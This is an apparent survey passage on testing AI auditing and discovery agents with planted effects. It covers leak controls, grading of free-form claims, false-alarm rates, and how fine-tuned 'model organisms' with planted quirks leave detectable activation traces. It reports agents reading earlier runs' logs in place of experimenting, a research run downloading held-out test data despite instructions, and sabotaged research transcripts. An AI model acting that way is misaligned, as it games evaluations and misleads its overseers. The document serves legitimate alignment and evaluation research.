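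Two of the audits use tables of 16 workflow configurations like those in *WhatWorkedBench*. The original agent sees two scores, requests eight more and predicts the other six. On yacht-hull resistance data, it scored 0.768 for its account of what each option does. None of the 96 agents without measurements came close enough to count as matching it, and the best scored 0.464. On radar data, the original agent scored 0.655 and the best of the 96 scored 0.417.

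The scores of the agents without measurements show how much prior knowledge helps. Ning and colleagues calculated that using only the eight purchased measurements on the yacht data, and filling in the average of the two starting scores everywhere else, would score 0.299. The best of 96 agents without measurements beat that using only its general knowledge of how such options behave. Typical attempts scored lower than this one, but it shows that a score of 0.4 is possible without measurements.

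In another audit, the protocol detected a result that did not depend on experiments. The task was a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within several limits. The original agent scored 0.935, but an agent without feedback found two solutions that scored slightly higher.

A result that needs experiments may still be hard to repeat. When Ning and colleagues restarted the agent with real measurements, it reached its original level in nine of 30 attempts on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data, but it never did so with empty replies. These differences were too uncertain to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance for showing that feedback helped. A designer who reports one successful run should also report how many fresh runs succeed.

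The complete audit of a database-tuning task took 504 sessions with an inexpensive model and cost $61. The same procedure would cost much more for machine learning research. If one attempt costs $100, just the 96 attempts without experiments would cost $9,600. Ning and colleagues also collected and checked all the records themselves, so nobody independent has yet certified a result this way. The bound applies only to the model they tested. A later model with more knowledge might recover the same result, so the audit needs repeating when the models change.

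For a planted task, the designer can withhold the experiments, count the agents' correct answers, and check whether they do clearly better than blind guessing. Requiring zero correct answers would be too strict when there are few possible answers. If the answer is one of 32 samples, for example, 96 blind guesses would include at least one correct answer 95% of the time even if nothing had leaked.

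### Leaks and the cost of closing them

When agents do better than blind guessing, the designer has to find out how, because the model may have remembered the answer. To counter this, both Wiemann and colleagues and ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) invent laws that contradict textbooks and keep worlds private so that future models cannot train on them. Inventing laws makes the tasks less like real science, and privacy makes errors harder to find. Shetty and Braga-Neto could identify the two faulty worlds in DiscoverPhysics because those worlds' grading rules were public, but outsiders cannot check the private half in the same way.

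Inventing a law can also fail to prevent guessing if a language model does the inventing, because a model that tries to think of an unusual law may choose one that a similar model would guess first. ARIA raises this concern about its own method but does not test it. Having people invent the laws, or drawing them at random from a wide set, would reduce the risk but take more work to set up.

The program that generates Lorup's tasks is public, which is another way the problems could leak. To prevent this, the program calculates each problem from a secret key and a serial number, so someone who runs it without the key gets different problems. Every distributed file also contains a marker string that lets model developers exclude it from training data, but this works only if they choose to filter for it.

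A key cannot protect a family with few possible problems. Lorup compared 3,000 training problems with the development problems at each level and found no repeated answer in 22 of the 27 families. Four of the other five draw their answers from a fixed collection, so a model trained on them could learn which readings go with which answer, and only a larger collection would prevent this.

Because the key is secret, outside teams have to test their agents through Lorup's online service and cannot inspect the problems first. The service always uses the same test problems and reports whether each answer was right, so a team could retry a problem until it learned the answer. Limiting attempts would prevent this. Changing the key from time to time would too, but older scores would then refer to different problems.

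Agents can also find answers in files from earlier runs. ARIA's agent, Albert, has up to 24 hours to work out about five rules in each of five virtual worlds, using three to six simulated instruments. It divides the work between language-model roles that propose hypotheses, choose which to test, and run the experiments. When early versions left old logs or shared folders visible, agents sometimes tried to read previous attempts rather than run new experiments. ARIA doesn't report how often this happened or how much it raised scores. It considers the behaviour reasonable, since old logs are useful evidence. But the runs were no longer independent, which would invalidate calculations that assume independence, such as the 4.7% bound.

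ARIA now runs each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to other runs, and restricts what the agent can remember. This makes the test less realistic, because real researchers learn from earlier projects. In a separate task about mixing alloys, ARIA let agents save general advice about strategy but not specific values or answers. The extra memory helped surprisingly little, so little may be lost by removing it. Shetty and Braga-Neto instead let their runs share a memory of lessons from past proposals, and they acknowledge that this makes the runs less independent.

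Even without a leak, ARIA's scoring rewards guessing, because it counts the correct rules in the best of three runs and doesn't penalize wrong ones. A rule that an agent guesses by luck in one run out of ten has a 27% chance of appearing in at least one of three runs. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three of the five. These figures are best read as upper limits on what the models reliably discover.

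Web access is the hardest leak to close without changing the task, because looking things up is part of research. Blocking the web is simple, but it removes software documentation that an honest agent needs. Ning and colleagues keep access open and record every query and everything the agent reads. In their database-tuning task, the original agent read two pages of documentation before it began and then scored 0.886. All 96 agents without measurements received the same two pages, and the best scored 0.673, so the pages alone were not enough to reach the original score. This control needs a recording system and a new set of attempts for each investigation. It also detects a leak only after the agent has used it, and the designer then has to discard the run.

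Models with planted behaviours have an additional channel, since fine-tuning can leave traces in the weights that point to the planted behaviour.

### What to tell the agent

The instructions can also give away part of the answer. Lorup tells agents exactly what kind of effect to look for, such as one contaminated sample or one faulty line of code. Wiemann and colleagues tell agents only that the laws of physics may differ from ours, not whether there are hidden particles or which part of the force law has changed. A designer could go further and give an agent a dataset without mentioning that it contains a planted effect.

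Telling the agent what kind of effect to look for makes grading easier, but it spares the agent from having to think of the hypothesis. When Lorup added hidden structure to single questions but still described the possible models, GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven or eight of every eight problems. With a programming tool, it searched all the structures the description allowed. In DiscoverPhysics, where the agent has no such description, the most common failure was never considering the right kind of law. The tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a full description can let an agent solve by computation a problem that would otherwise require imagination.

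Even a one-sentence hint in the instructions can affect a comparison. Shetty and Braga-Neto's agent reached a set level of understanding in all eight runs when the experiments could reveal the law, but in only one of eight runs in the comparison group. However, only the first group's instructions mentioned that each body had a property of its own. The researchers acknowledge this and therefore treat the result as a check that their test world works, not as a measure of ability. Any comparison between two versions of a task needs the same hints in both.

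The teams that run LIGO and Virgo, detectors built to find gravitational waves, have tested themselves with unannounced false signals, called blind injections. A few people had permission to add one to the instruments in secret, and everyone else knew only that this might happen. In September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong candidate. The teams analysed it for months and prepared a paper as if it were real, then learned in March 2011 that it was an injection.

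The exercise tested the physicists' judgement as well as the software's ability to recognise a signal. Working with real noise, they had to decide whether there was something to report, rule out instrument faults and agree on how confident to be. Because the candidate could have been a genuine discovery, they had reason to avoid both dismissing it and accepting it too easily. The exercise took a large collaboration months of work. Designers of planted tasks for AI agents can copy it with less work, repeat it hundreds of times and include cases with nothing planted to reveal false alarms.

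The share of datasets with a planted effect should be chosen carefully, because it affects how much evidence an agent should demand. Suppose an agent finds a pattern that is three times as likely if an effect is present as if it is absent. If the agent knows that half of the datasets contain an effect, the odds are 3 to 1 and it should be 75% confident. If only one dataset in 20 contains an effect, as may be closer to real research, the odds are 3 to 19 and it should be only 14% confident. An agent that learns how much evidence to demand from tasks that always contain an effect may therefore report far too many effects elsewhere.

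If the agent isn't told about the effect, it has to search more widely and needs a larger budget. When it fails, the designer cannot easily tell whether the agent overlooked the evidence or was studying something else. The agent may also report a real pattern that nobody planted, which someone then has to check.

A designer can measure the effect of telling agents that there is something to find by giving the same hidden system to separate groups of agents with different instructions. If a set of training images is mislabelled, for example, the designer could tell one group that some labels are wrong, another that there may or may not be a problem with the data, and a third only that the model needs a review. If most agents succeed in the first group and few in the third, the task mainly shows that they can confirm a problem someone else has pointed out.

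## Grading a free-form claim against the planted effect

An agent's final claim rarely repeats the wording of the answer key, so a person or a program has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. This grader will reject some correct claims if it is strict and accept some wrong ones if it is lenient.

### Five ways to compare a claim with the key

Exact match is the strictest method because it accepts only an answer identical to the key. It works when the answer has a single form, such as the number of the one contaminated sample. It is too strict for formulas and programs. If the key is *y* = 2(*x* + 1), exact match rejects *y* = 2*x* + 2, which is the same rule.

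A grader can avoid this by testing whether two rules behave the same, as Lorup does by comparing them on all 1,000 permitted triples of numbers. The result can depend on which inputs are allowed, since *x*² and |*x*| agree on −1, 0 and 1 but differ at 2. If there are too many inputs to check, the grader has to sample them. When two rules disagree on one input in 1,000, the grader needs about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. Testing an effect with a rare trigger therefore requires choosing inputs that include the trigger. Comparing outputs cannot grade a claim about how a network works, since two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways.

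A claimed causal graph is often partly right, so graders count its mistakes. The structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the claimed graph into the true one. It treats all arrows as equally important. If *A* affects *B* and *B* affects *Y*, omitting either arrow gives a distance of 1, but an agent that omits the arrow from *A* to *B* still knows that changing *B* changes *Y*, while an agent that omits the arrow from *B* to *Y* wrongly concludes that nothing affects *Y*.

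The distance also favours agents that claim very little. Ten variables allow 90 possible arrows, so if the true graph has nine, an agent that draws none is right about the other 81. Precision, the share of claimed arrows that are true, and recall, the share of true arrows that the agent claimed, give a better picture, because an empty graph has a recall of zero. Graders often combine them in the F1 score:

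F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A grader can ignore the form of the claim and test its predictions by running the agent's equation or program on unseen inputs and measuring the error. But a false explanation can predict well, as the confounded system of *X*, *Y* and *Z* showed, and good decisions often rested on false beliefs in the workflows that Ning and colleagues measured in full.

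The most flexible method is to have a language model judge whether the claim matches the key. Unlike the other methods, this one can grade ordinary prose, but it can accept wrong claims and reject correct ones.

### Good predictions with poor explanations

*EurekaBench*, from October 2026, measures how far prediction and explanation can diverge. Its 26 problems come from current research in six fields. Scientists have only partly solved them, and none contains a planted effect. An agent has four hours to run experiments, mostly in simulators, and then submits a written explanation and a program that makes predictions.

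The grading has three parts. Two judge models check whether the explanation contradicts basic assumptions of the field. A program compares the predictions with held-out data. The judges then answer yes-or-no questions (306 across all the problems) about whether particular insights follow from the explanation. They may run their own experiments but may not change the explanation or fill its gaps from their own knowledge.

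GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 47.4% for prediction, close to the human scientists' solutions at 48.8%. For insight, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.4%, compared with 69.7% for the human solutions. GPT-6 Astra's explanations contradicted basic assumptions in 10 of the 26 problems, and Claude Fable 5.1's did so in 15. In comparisons between two agents on the same problem, excluding ties, the agent with the better predictions had the lower insight score 39.9% of the time. This would happen half the time if the two scores were unrelated, so prediction is only a weak guide to insight.

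The gap between agents and people is probably smaller than it appears in these figures. The insight questions draw partly on the scientists' own findings, which gives the human solutions an advantage, and the scientists had no four-hour limit. But the judges may have been too generous to the agents. A fusion researcher who reviewed several submissions liked Claude Fable 5.1's best, but compared it to the work of a master's student.

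Much of the credit also comes from the judges' own experiments. When the judges had no simulator and accepted only insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. This stricter test is better suited to grading discovery because it measures what the agent had found out, while the higher score measures what a capable reader could learn from the agent's explanation.

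The questions also have to stay secret. When *EurekaBench* showed them to Claude Fable 5.1 in advance on two problems, the insight part of the model's overall score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other.

### Ten guesses and a model as judge

AuditBench's answer key is a short description of each quirk, such as "Gets drastically more peppy as conversations progress". Sheshadri and colleagues tell the agent that the model has a planted quirk and encourage it to finish with close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the key and all the guesses and gives a single verdict. One correct guess is enough, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. The judge's instructions rule out vague observations, so a guess has to capture the core of the behaviour.

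The rule is reasonable for comparing tools, since the agent gets ten guesses with each. It is less suitable for measuring discovery, because the paper lists all 14 behaviours. An agent that knew the list could name any ten without messaging the model. It would be right 10/14 of the time, or 71%, compared with 58% for the real agent using the best tool. The published results do not have this problem, because the agent's underlying model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out before the list did. A newer model may have seen the list in training.

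Extra guesses also hide differences between agents. Let *p* be the probability that an agent identifies the quirk by investigating. If it fails, it makes *k* random guesses from a known list of *m* behaviours. Its expected score is then:

score = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*/*m*

With the 14 behaviours of AuditBench, this gives:

| Guesses allowed | No investigation | Identifies 30% of quirks | Identifies 60% of quirks | List length that keeps blind success at 5% |
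|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 35% | 63% | 20 |
| 3 | 21% | 45% | 69% | 60 |
| 10 | 71% | 80% | 89% | 200 |

An agent that is twice as good at investigating scores 28 percentage points higher when it is allowed one guess, but only 9 points higher when it is allowed ten.

Hiding the list prevents an agent from naming its entries directly, but some are easy to guess. Flattery and encouraging emotional attachment are among the first faults anyone would suspect in a chatbot. Without running new investigations, designers can measure how well such guesses score by grading the ten guesses an agent made about one model against the keys for the other quirks. If guesses about the model that favours Russia also match the flattery key in 30% of runs, a generic list scores about 30% on flattery.

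Some scoring rules allow several guesses but give less reward for listing everything. If an agent ranks its guesses and earns 1/*r* for a correct guess in position *r*, naming ten of the 14 behaviours in random order earns 0.21 on average, instead of the 0.71 it would earn if position didn't matter. Another option is to subtract a penalty *c* for each wrong guess. Adding a guess with probability *q* of being right then changes the expected score by *q* − *c*(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 0.25, an agent gains only from guesses it considers more than 20% likely.

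Long lists also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated guesses, a list of ten unrelated guesses has an 18% chance of at least one false match. Broad guesses can also match more than one behaviour. AuditBench's 14 behaviours include flattering users and deferring to them when they are wrong, and "the model is sycophantic" could describe either. If the judge accepted this answer for both, one vague guess would get credit for two behaviours. Before using a judge, designers should test it on answers that people have already graded, including correct paraphrases, near misses and vague answers.

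### Grading by claim number

Designers can avoid judging prose by giving the agent a numbered list of claims, some of which they have falsified. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) used this method in *DiscoveryAgent* to test agents that audit research. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a stated limitation or describing a validation that never took place. The auditing agent labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. A program then compared the list numbers of the claims labelled "misrepresented" with those of the falsified claims, so the wording of the agent's answer could not affect its score.

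With access to the full research record, an auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol had an average F1 score of 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, so it could not recognise the falsified claims by their style alone. An auditor that blindly labelled all 50 claims as misrepresented would score higher, at 0.67, because its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%. The low score without the record therefore probably reflects caution as well as a lack of information. Reporting how many falsified claims the auditor caught and how many intact ones it flagged would show whether this is right.

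Numbered claims make the task easier than a real audit, because the auditor never has to work out where an error might be. It can also get credit for flagging the right claim for the wrong reason. Queen and colleagues removed the list of claims in a small study with people. Eight researchers each had an hour to find errors in a paper written by an AI system, and four of them could question an audit agent. All eight described the errors in their own words, so the graders needed separate rules to match their findings to the inserted errors. Of the 33 findings from the group with the agent, 14 matched, compared with 1 of 21 from the group without it. The unmatched findings may still have been correct, because the paper could have contained errors that nobody had inserted.

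### Tasks with nothing planted

The 25 intact claims show how often an auditor raises a false alarm. AuditBench has no such control. All 56 of its models have a quirk, so an agent that always reports something is never penalized for it.

False alarms matter most when real effects are rare. Suppose an agent detects 58% of quirks, like the best AuditBench configuration, and also reports a quirk in 20% of normal models. Suppose too that only 5% of models have a quirk. (The 20% and 5% are invented.) Among 1,000 models, 50 have a quirk and the agent detects 29 of them. It also raises 190 false alarms among the other 950. The share of its reports that are right is:

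29 / (29 + 190) ≈ 13%

Even if the agent detected every quirk, this share would rise only to 21%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 75%. If every model in a benchmark had a quirk, better detection would raise the agent's score but fewer false alarms would not, even though reducing false alarms is much more valuable.

Real false-alarm rates can be even higher. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged research records and 17 of 49 clean ones. At these rates, if 1% of records were sabotaged, only 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged ones. The researchers told the auditors to start from a 50% chance of sabotage, so auditors who expected it to be rare might flag fewer clean records.

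Designers need a fair number of clean tasks to measure the false-alarm rate. An agent that raises no false alarms on 20 clean models could still have a true rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If the rate were that high, only 18% of its reports in the example above would be right. Designers should also fine-tune the clean models on neutral data, or the agent could identify the models with planted effects just by detecting that they had been fine-tuned.

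The instructions have to let the agent report that it found nothing. AuditBench tells the agent that a quirk exists, so the agent would probably name one even in a clean model. An agent allowed to report nothing will probably also miss some quirks it would otherwise have guessed, so detection and false-alarm rates are comparable only if they are measured with the same instructions.

### When people wrote the key

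When nobody has planted an effect, graders sometimes use a published explanation as the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six published analyses of circuits in language models. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the parts of a circuit and ran experiments to work out what each part did. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions.

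The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, but those were not always reliable. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may still fit the narrow task the researchers chose it for, but an agent that correctly reported the broader behaviour would lose credit.

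The scores also did not reward good experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments, possibly because it had already memorised some of the answers. When asked directly, it listed the parts of one well-known circuit and their functions from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the circuit during its investigation. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised this circuit. Memorisation does not fully explain the result, because performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than about 70% of the experimental signal with noise.

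Guessing was another problem because one of the circuits had only two published descriptions, so a judge choosing between them at random would be right half the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no written answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well an agent had grouped the heads by function. On the well-known circuit, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the experts' groupings (a rank correlation of 0.74). On the circuit for the same task in Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship (0.03). The test also cannot check a written description, since an agent could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

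A compiled network avoids these problems, but a planted quirk only partly avoids them, because its designers' short description can be as incomplete as a published explanation.

### True findings that nobody planted

An agent may also report a real effect that is missing from the answer key. Llama 3.3 70B had its own habits before anyone planted a quirk in it, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these make it harder to decide when an agent has succeeded. Planting can add other effects, such as the invented user messages in the first version of AuditBench. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* notes that an auditor's wrong answer about sabotage may usefully correct an unrelated bug.

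A finding outside the key can be more important than anything in it. While investigating a research run on protein mutations, an audit agent in Queen and colleagues' project discovered that the run had downloaded the held-out test data, despite instructions not to. Nobody had inserted this error, so a grader with only a list of inserted errors would have given the discovery no credit. The researchers restored the project to an earlier point and repeated the later work with tighter restrictions.

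The simplest way to treat unplanned findings is to ignore them. *EurekaBench* gives no insight credit for a finding that does not answer one of its questions, and lists this as a limitation. Ignoring unplanned findings does little harm when an agent has ten guesses, because a real but unplanned effect uses up only one. But an agent with a single guess would fail even though it discovered something true.

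Penalising every claim outside the answer key discourages agents from padding their lists, but it also penalises real discoveries that the designers didn't plant. An agent would then score best by predicting what the designers were likely to plant and leaving out anything else it found. Training agents on this score could teach them to withhold true findings.

Checking unexpected claims by experiment is fairer but takes more work, especially for a trained model. The agent has to state its claim precisely enough to test. Suppose it reports that the model gives unusually short answers to questions about tax. The designers could ask both the planted model and the original 100 tax questions and 100 similar questions on other topics. If the planted model's tax answers are no shorter than its other answers, the claim is false. If both models give shorter answers about tax, the difference existed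 before the planting. If only the planted model does, the designers have found a side effect of the planting, which they should add to the key.

This check takes 400 replies per claim. Running AuditBench's 56 models 16 times each with one tool produces up to 8,960 guesses, so checking them all would take about 3.6 million replies. Checking only the agent's top-ranked guess from each run would take about 360,000, and merging duplicates would reduce this further. If all 8,960 claims were false, a test at the 5% significance level would still confirm about 450 of them by chance. Designers should therefore test each passing claim again on new questions before giving it credit.

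## Testing whether a planted behaviour resembles a natural one

A model organism is a fair test only if its quirk is about as hard to find as a fault that arose naturally, and for the same reasons. Trigger and counterfactual rates measure the model's behaviour, but they don't show whether fine-tuning also changed its activations, damaged its other abilities or left it prone to repeating its training data. Any of these side effects could make a detection tool look better or worse than it would on a natural fault.

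### Traces in the activations

Researchers plant most quirks by narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training examples concern one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple subtraction of activations often reveals that subject. They examined 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and most of the others gave harmful medical, financial or sports advice, or kept a secret word.

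The method requires the original model, the fine-tuned model and text that has nothing to do with the quirk. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions.
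4. Turn each average into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes.

If *h*ᵢⱼ stands for the activations at position *j* of passage *i*, the average difference at that position is:

*d*ⱼ = (1/10,000) × Σᵢ [*h*ᵢⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ᵢⱼ(original)]

Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular passage. If the differences vary between passages with a standard deviation of 1, their average over 10,000 passages has a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so a constant shift of 0.1 stands out.

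Two methods turn the average into words. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which converts activations into probabilities for the next token. A Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow, so that the model names whatever the average represents. With the Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the 20 most likely tokens were relevant to the quirk, depending on the model and the kind of organism.

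Adding the average back to the activations, a technique called steering, produces text that resembles the training data. When Minder and colleagues steered a model with false beliefs about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write up a method for baking cakes.

They then gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to an agent built on GPT-5. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the tokens and steered answers did so for only 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. On detailed answers, the first agent scored 30% and the second 1%. Even with no questions, the first agent identified the broad subject for 82% of the organisms.

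### Why a natural behaviour might leave no trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the text is about. They tested this by removing the trace while the model was running. At every position, they replaced only the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. The loss on the planted documents rose in all three models, so the trace had helped there. On ordinary text the loss fell in two of the three, as expected from overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much in training that the result for ordinary text was inconclusive.

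A fault that develops in ordinary training would come from a small part of a large and varied dataset. Training would not favour a constant shift in the activations towards the fault's subject, because that would raise the loss on everything else. The fault could still change the activations in the situations that trigger it, but this would barely move the average. If a behaviour shifts the activations by 1 in one passage out of 1,000, the average moves by 0.001, far less than the standard error of 0.01.

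Some evidence supports this argument. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and weaker traces of training for a moderately narrow field. In another test, they subtracted a raw model from an organism made from its chatbot version, so the difference included the chat training as well as the quirk. The agent still did about as well, because the narrow training at the end dominated.

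So a tool that succeeds by finding a constant shift may fail on a natural fault that comes from broad training. But developers also fine-tune models on narrow material, and a fault introduced that way could leave a trace like that of a planted fault.

### The same quirk planted in seven ways

Because of these traces, detection results may depend on how researchers planted the quirk. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting each of three harmless quirks with seven methods. The quirks are a set of eight false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines when the subject is military. Most of the models come from OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose complete training data are public, and the rest from Google's Gemma 3 1B. The current version of the study has 61 trained models, up from 54 in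 the version presented at the ICML conference.

Six of the seven methods fine-tune a finished model. Each combines one of three kinds of training (synthetic documents, transcript distillation or DPO) with one of two kinds of data, either quirk examples alone or an equal mix of quirk examples and unrelated text.

The seventh method trains in the quirk during OLMo's DPO stage rather than in a separate stage. OLMo's developers ran the DPO stage on about 378,000 pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues changed or added a small share of these pairs so that the preferred answer showed the quirk, then repeated the whole stage. They were trying to approximate original training data that had included the quirk from the start.

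A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the seven versions showed it about equally often. They measured the rate on 435 prompts that should bring out the quirk. The figures below are for the OLMo models in the main comparison.

| Quirk | Rate in the original model | Range across the planted versions | Share of altered pairs in the integrated version |
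|---|---|---|---|
| False baking facts | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% | about 2.4% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% | about 1.2% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% | 1.8% |

The Italian food models are less closely matched than they appear from the raw percentages. Subtracting the original model's 3.0% leaves 11.5 percentage points for the strongest version, almost twice the 6.2 for the weakest. Some of the differences in detection for that quirk could therefore reflect its strength. The team left out the OLMo submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could often spot the quirk from ordinary replies, without looking inside the model.

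They applied four detection methods: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For steering and the oracle, a language model that did not know the quirk had to name it from the output. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the quirk counted the relevant tokens, which is an easier test.

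Detection varied widely between versions that behaved alike. In the last layer of the submarine models, the logit lens assigned 69% of the probability to relevant tokens when the model was trained on unmixed transcripts, but only 3% in the integrated version. The integrated version mentioned submarines slightly more often (80.5% of the time versus 75.2%). No ranking of the training methods held across all three quirks, and some rankings changed again when the team switched from OLMo to Gemma.

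The integrated version came closest to a consistent result. With the activation oracle and steering, it was the hardest or second hardest to detect, or very nearly so, for every quirk in both model families. The main exception was the logit lens on the Italian food quirk. This fits the idea that a separate, narrow stage of training makes a quirk easier to find. However, the integrated method changes only one stage of training, so it doesn't test faults that arise earlier.

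Randomness in training probably explains little of the variation. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the baking models with the data in two other random orders, and detection scores hardly changed. But the baking quirk was hard to detect in most versions, so the scores had little room to change, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other two quirks.

When the team replaced the adapted conversations used to train the submarine quirk with examples that a language model wrote from scratch, the new models were harder to interpret with every method tested. Nobody has identified which feature of the data caused this.

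### Mixing in unrelated data

The traces seem to come from training on a single subject, so the obvious remedy is to add other subjects. Minder and colleagues added ordinary text to a training set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 passages reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general subject.

Szablewski and colleagues also used equal parts and did not get a consistent reduction. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, mixing made the activation oracle much less accurate in two, made it much more accurate in two, and left its accuracy about the same in the other four.

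The two studies may disagree because they held different things constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of quirk documents, and in some models, especially a small Llama model, the added text also weakened the false beliefs. The quirk may therefore have seemed better hidden partly because it was weaker. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the training until mixed and unmixed versions showed the quirk equally often. They also used far fewer documents, between 224 and 1,440 for the document-trained OLMo models. Minder and colleagues found that using fewer documents also weakens the traces, so there may have been less for mixing to remove. Duplicates could also have affected the result, since they made up about 36% of the entries in the dataset used for mixing in some versions.

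Mixing can also introduce an artefact. Wang and colleagues, who planted the medical biases, found almost no trace in the activations of their unmixed models. When they mixed in chat data, the models' step-by-step reasoning became easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. One chat dataset contained many bulleted lists, and models trained with it used them in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. A designer should therefore measure the traces before trying to remove them.

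### Harder to detect, but not necessarily more natural

Szablewski and colleagues also found an easy way to make quirks harder to detect. They had each planted model (the teacher) answer a set of prompts, then fine-tuned a clean model from the other family (the student) on the answers. Students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did, but the activation oracle identified it in 16.3% of attempts on students, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models.

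The oracle was right in 28.9% of attempts when the teacher had learned from transcripts, but in only 5.6% when it had learned by DPO. Students of teachers fine-tuned with DPO were also harder to interpret than the integrated models (6.0% against 10.8%), and they need much less computing time. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that data written to teach a quirk have an unnatural style, and that students are not exposed to it because their teachers express the quirk in ordinary replies.

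These students are useful as hard test cases, but a low detection rate doesn't make them natural. A student still learns its quirk in a separate stage of fine-tuning. A tool may also fail for reasons unrelated to realism. In the main test, for example, sparse autoencoders scored above the noise level on only one of 12 models, and only barely. The team estimated that level by grading each model's results against the wrong quirk.

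### Damage that hides a quirk

Traces make planted behaviour too easy to find. Damage to the rest of the model can have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking a model organism against the original model on several measures besides its trigger and counterfactual rates:

- general knowledge, tested with the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, and knowledge of the field the quirk concerns
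- the quality of ordinary conversation, which a judge model grades on a standard set of questions called MT-Bench
- the naturalness of its reasoning, measured by whether a judge can tell the two models' solutions to school mathematics problems apart
- the naturalness of its activations, measured by how many of the tokens decoded from the average difference relate to the quirk

Each measure uses a scale where 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from the original model. The 11 earlier projects reviewed all reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

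Wang and colleagues then applied the measures to 80 of the released Pando models, which follow planted decision rules but give no reasons. These models' conversation quality was 86% of the original model's, and their naturalness score for reasoning was 0.47. A model trained to answer with a single yes or no may give no explanation even when an investigator asks for one, which makes tools that read the model's internals look more useful compared with questioning the model.

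The team trained the same 80 rules into models again, using DPO instead of imitation, which restored much of what the models had lost. They then ran nine tools on both versions. The logit lens's accuracy improved most on the models that recovered most in knowledge and conversation. Changes in the validation scores explained a further 25% of the variation in that improvement.

The released models from the Lottery study showed the same pattern. Across 19 of them, the logit lens found more relevant tokens in models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and better conversation (0.61). In one pair, both models stated the false baking facts about equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens found relevant tokens more often in the model that answered normally. These correlations don't prove that damage hides a quirk, because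 the 19 models cover three quirks that may differ both in how visible they are and in how much damage the training did.

Results from the medical models are evidence against a simple correction for damage. Wang and colleagues had an agent investigate 163 of them. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens found more relevant tokens in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it found fewer in those that conversed better (−0.40). A designer who knows only that an organism is damaged therefore cannot tell whether a tool's score is too high or too low.

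### Merging back towards the original model

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend training with DPO and then averaging the weights of the trained and original models:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights

For example, if fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, setting *q* to 0.8 lowers it to 0.58. Setting *q* to 1 gives the full organism, and setting it to 0 removes the quirk.

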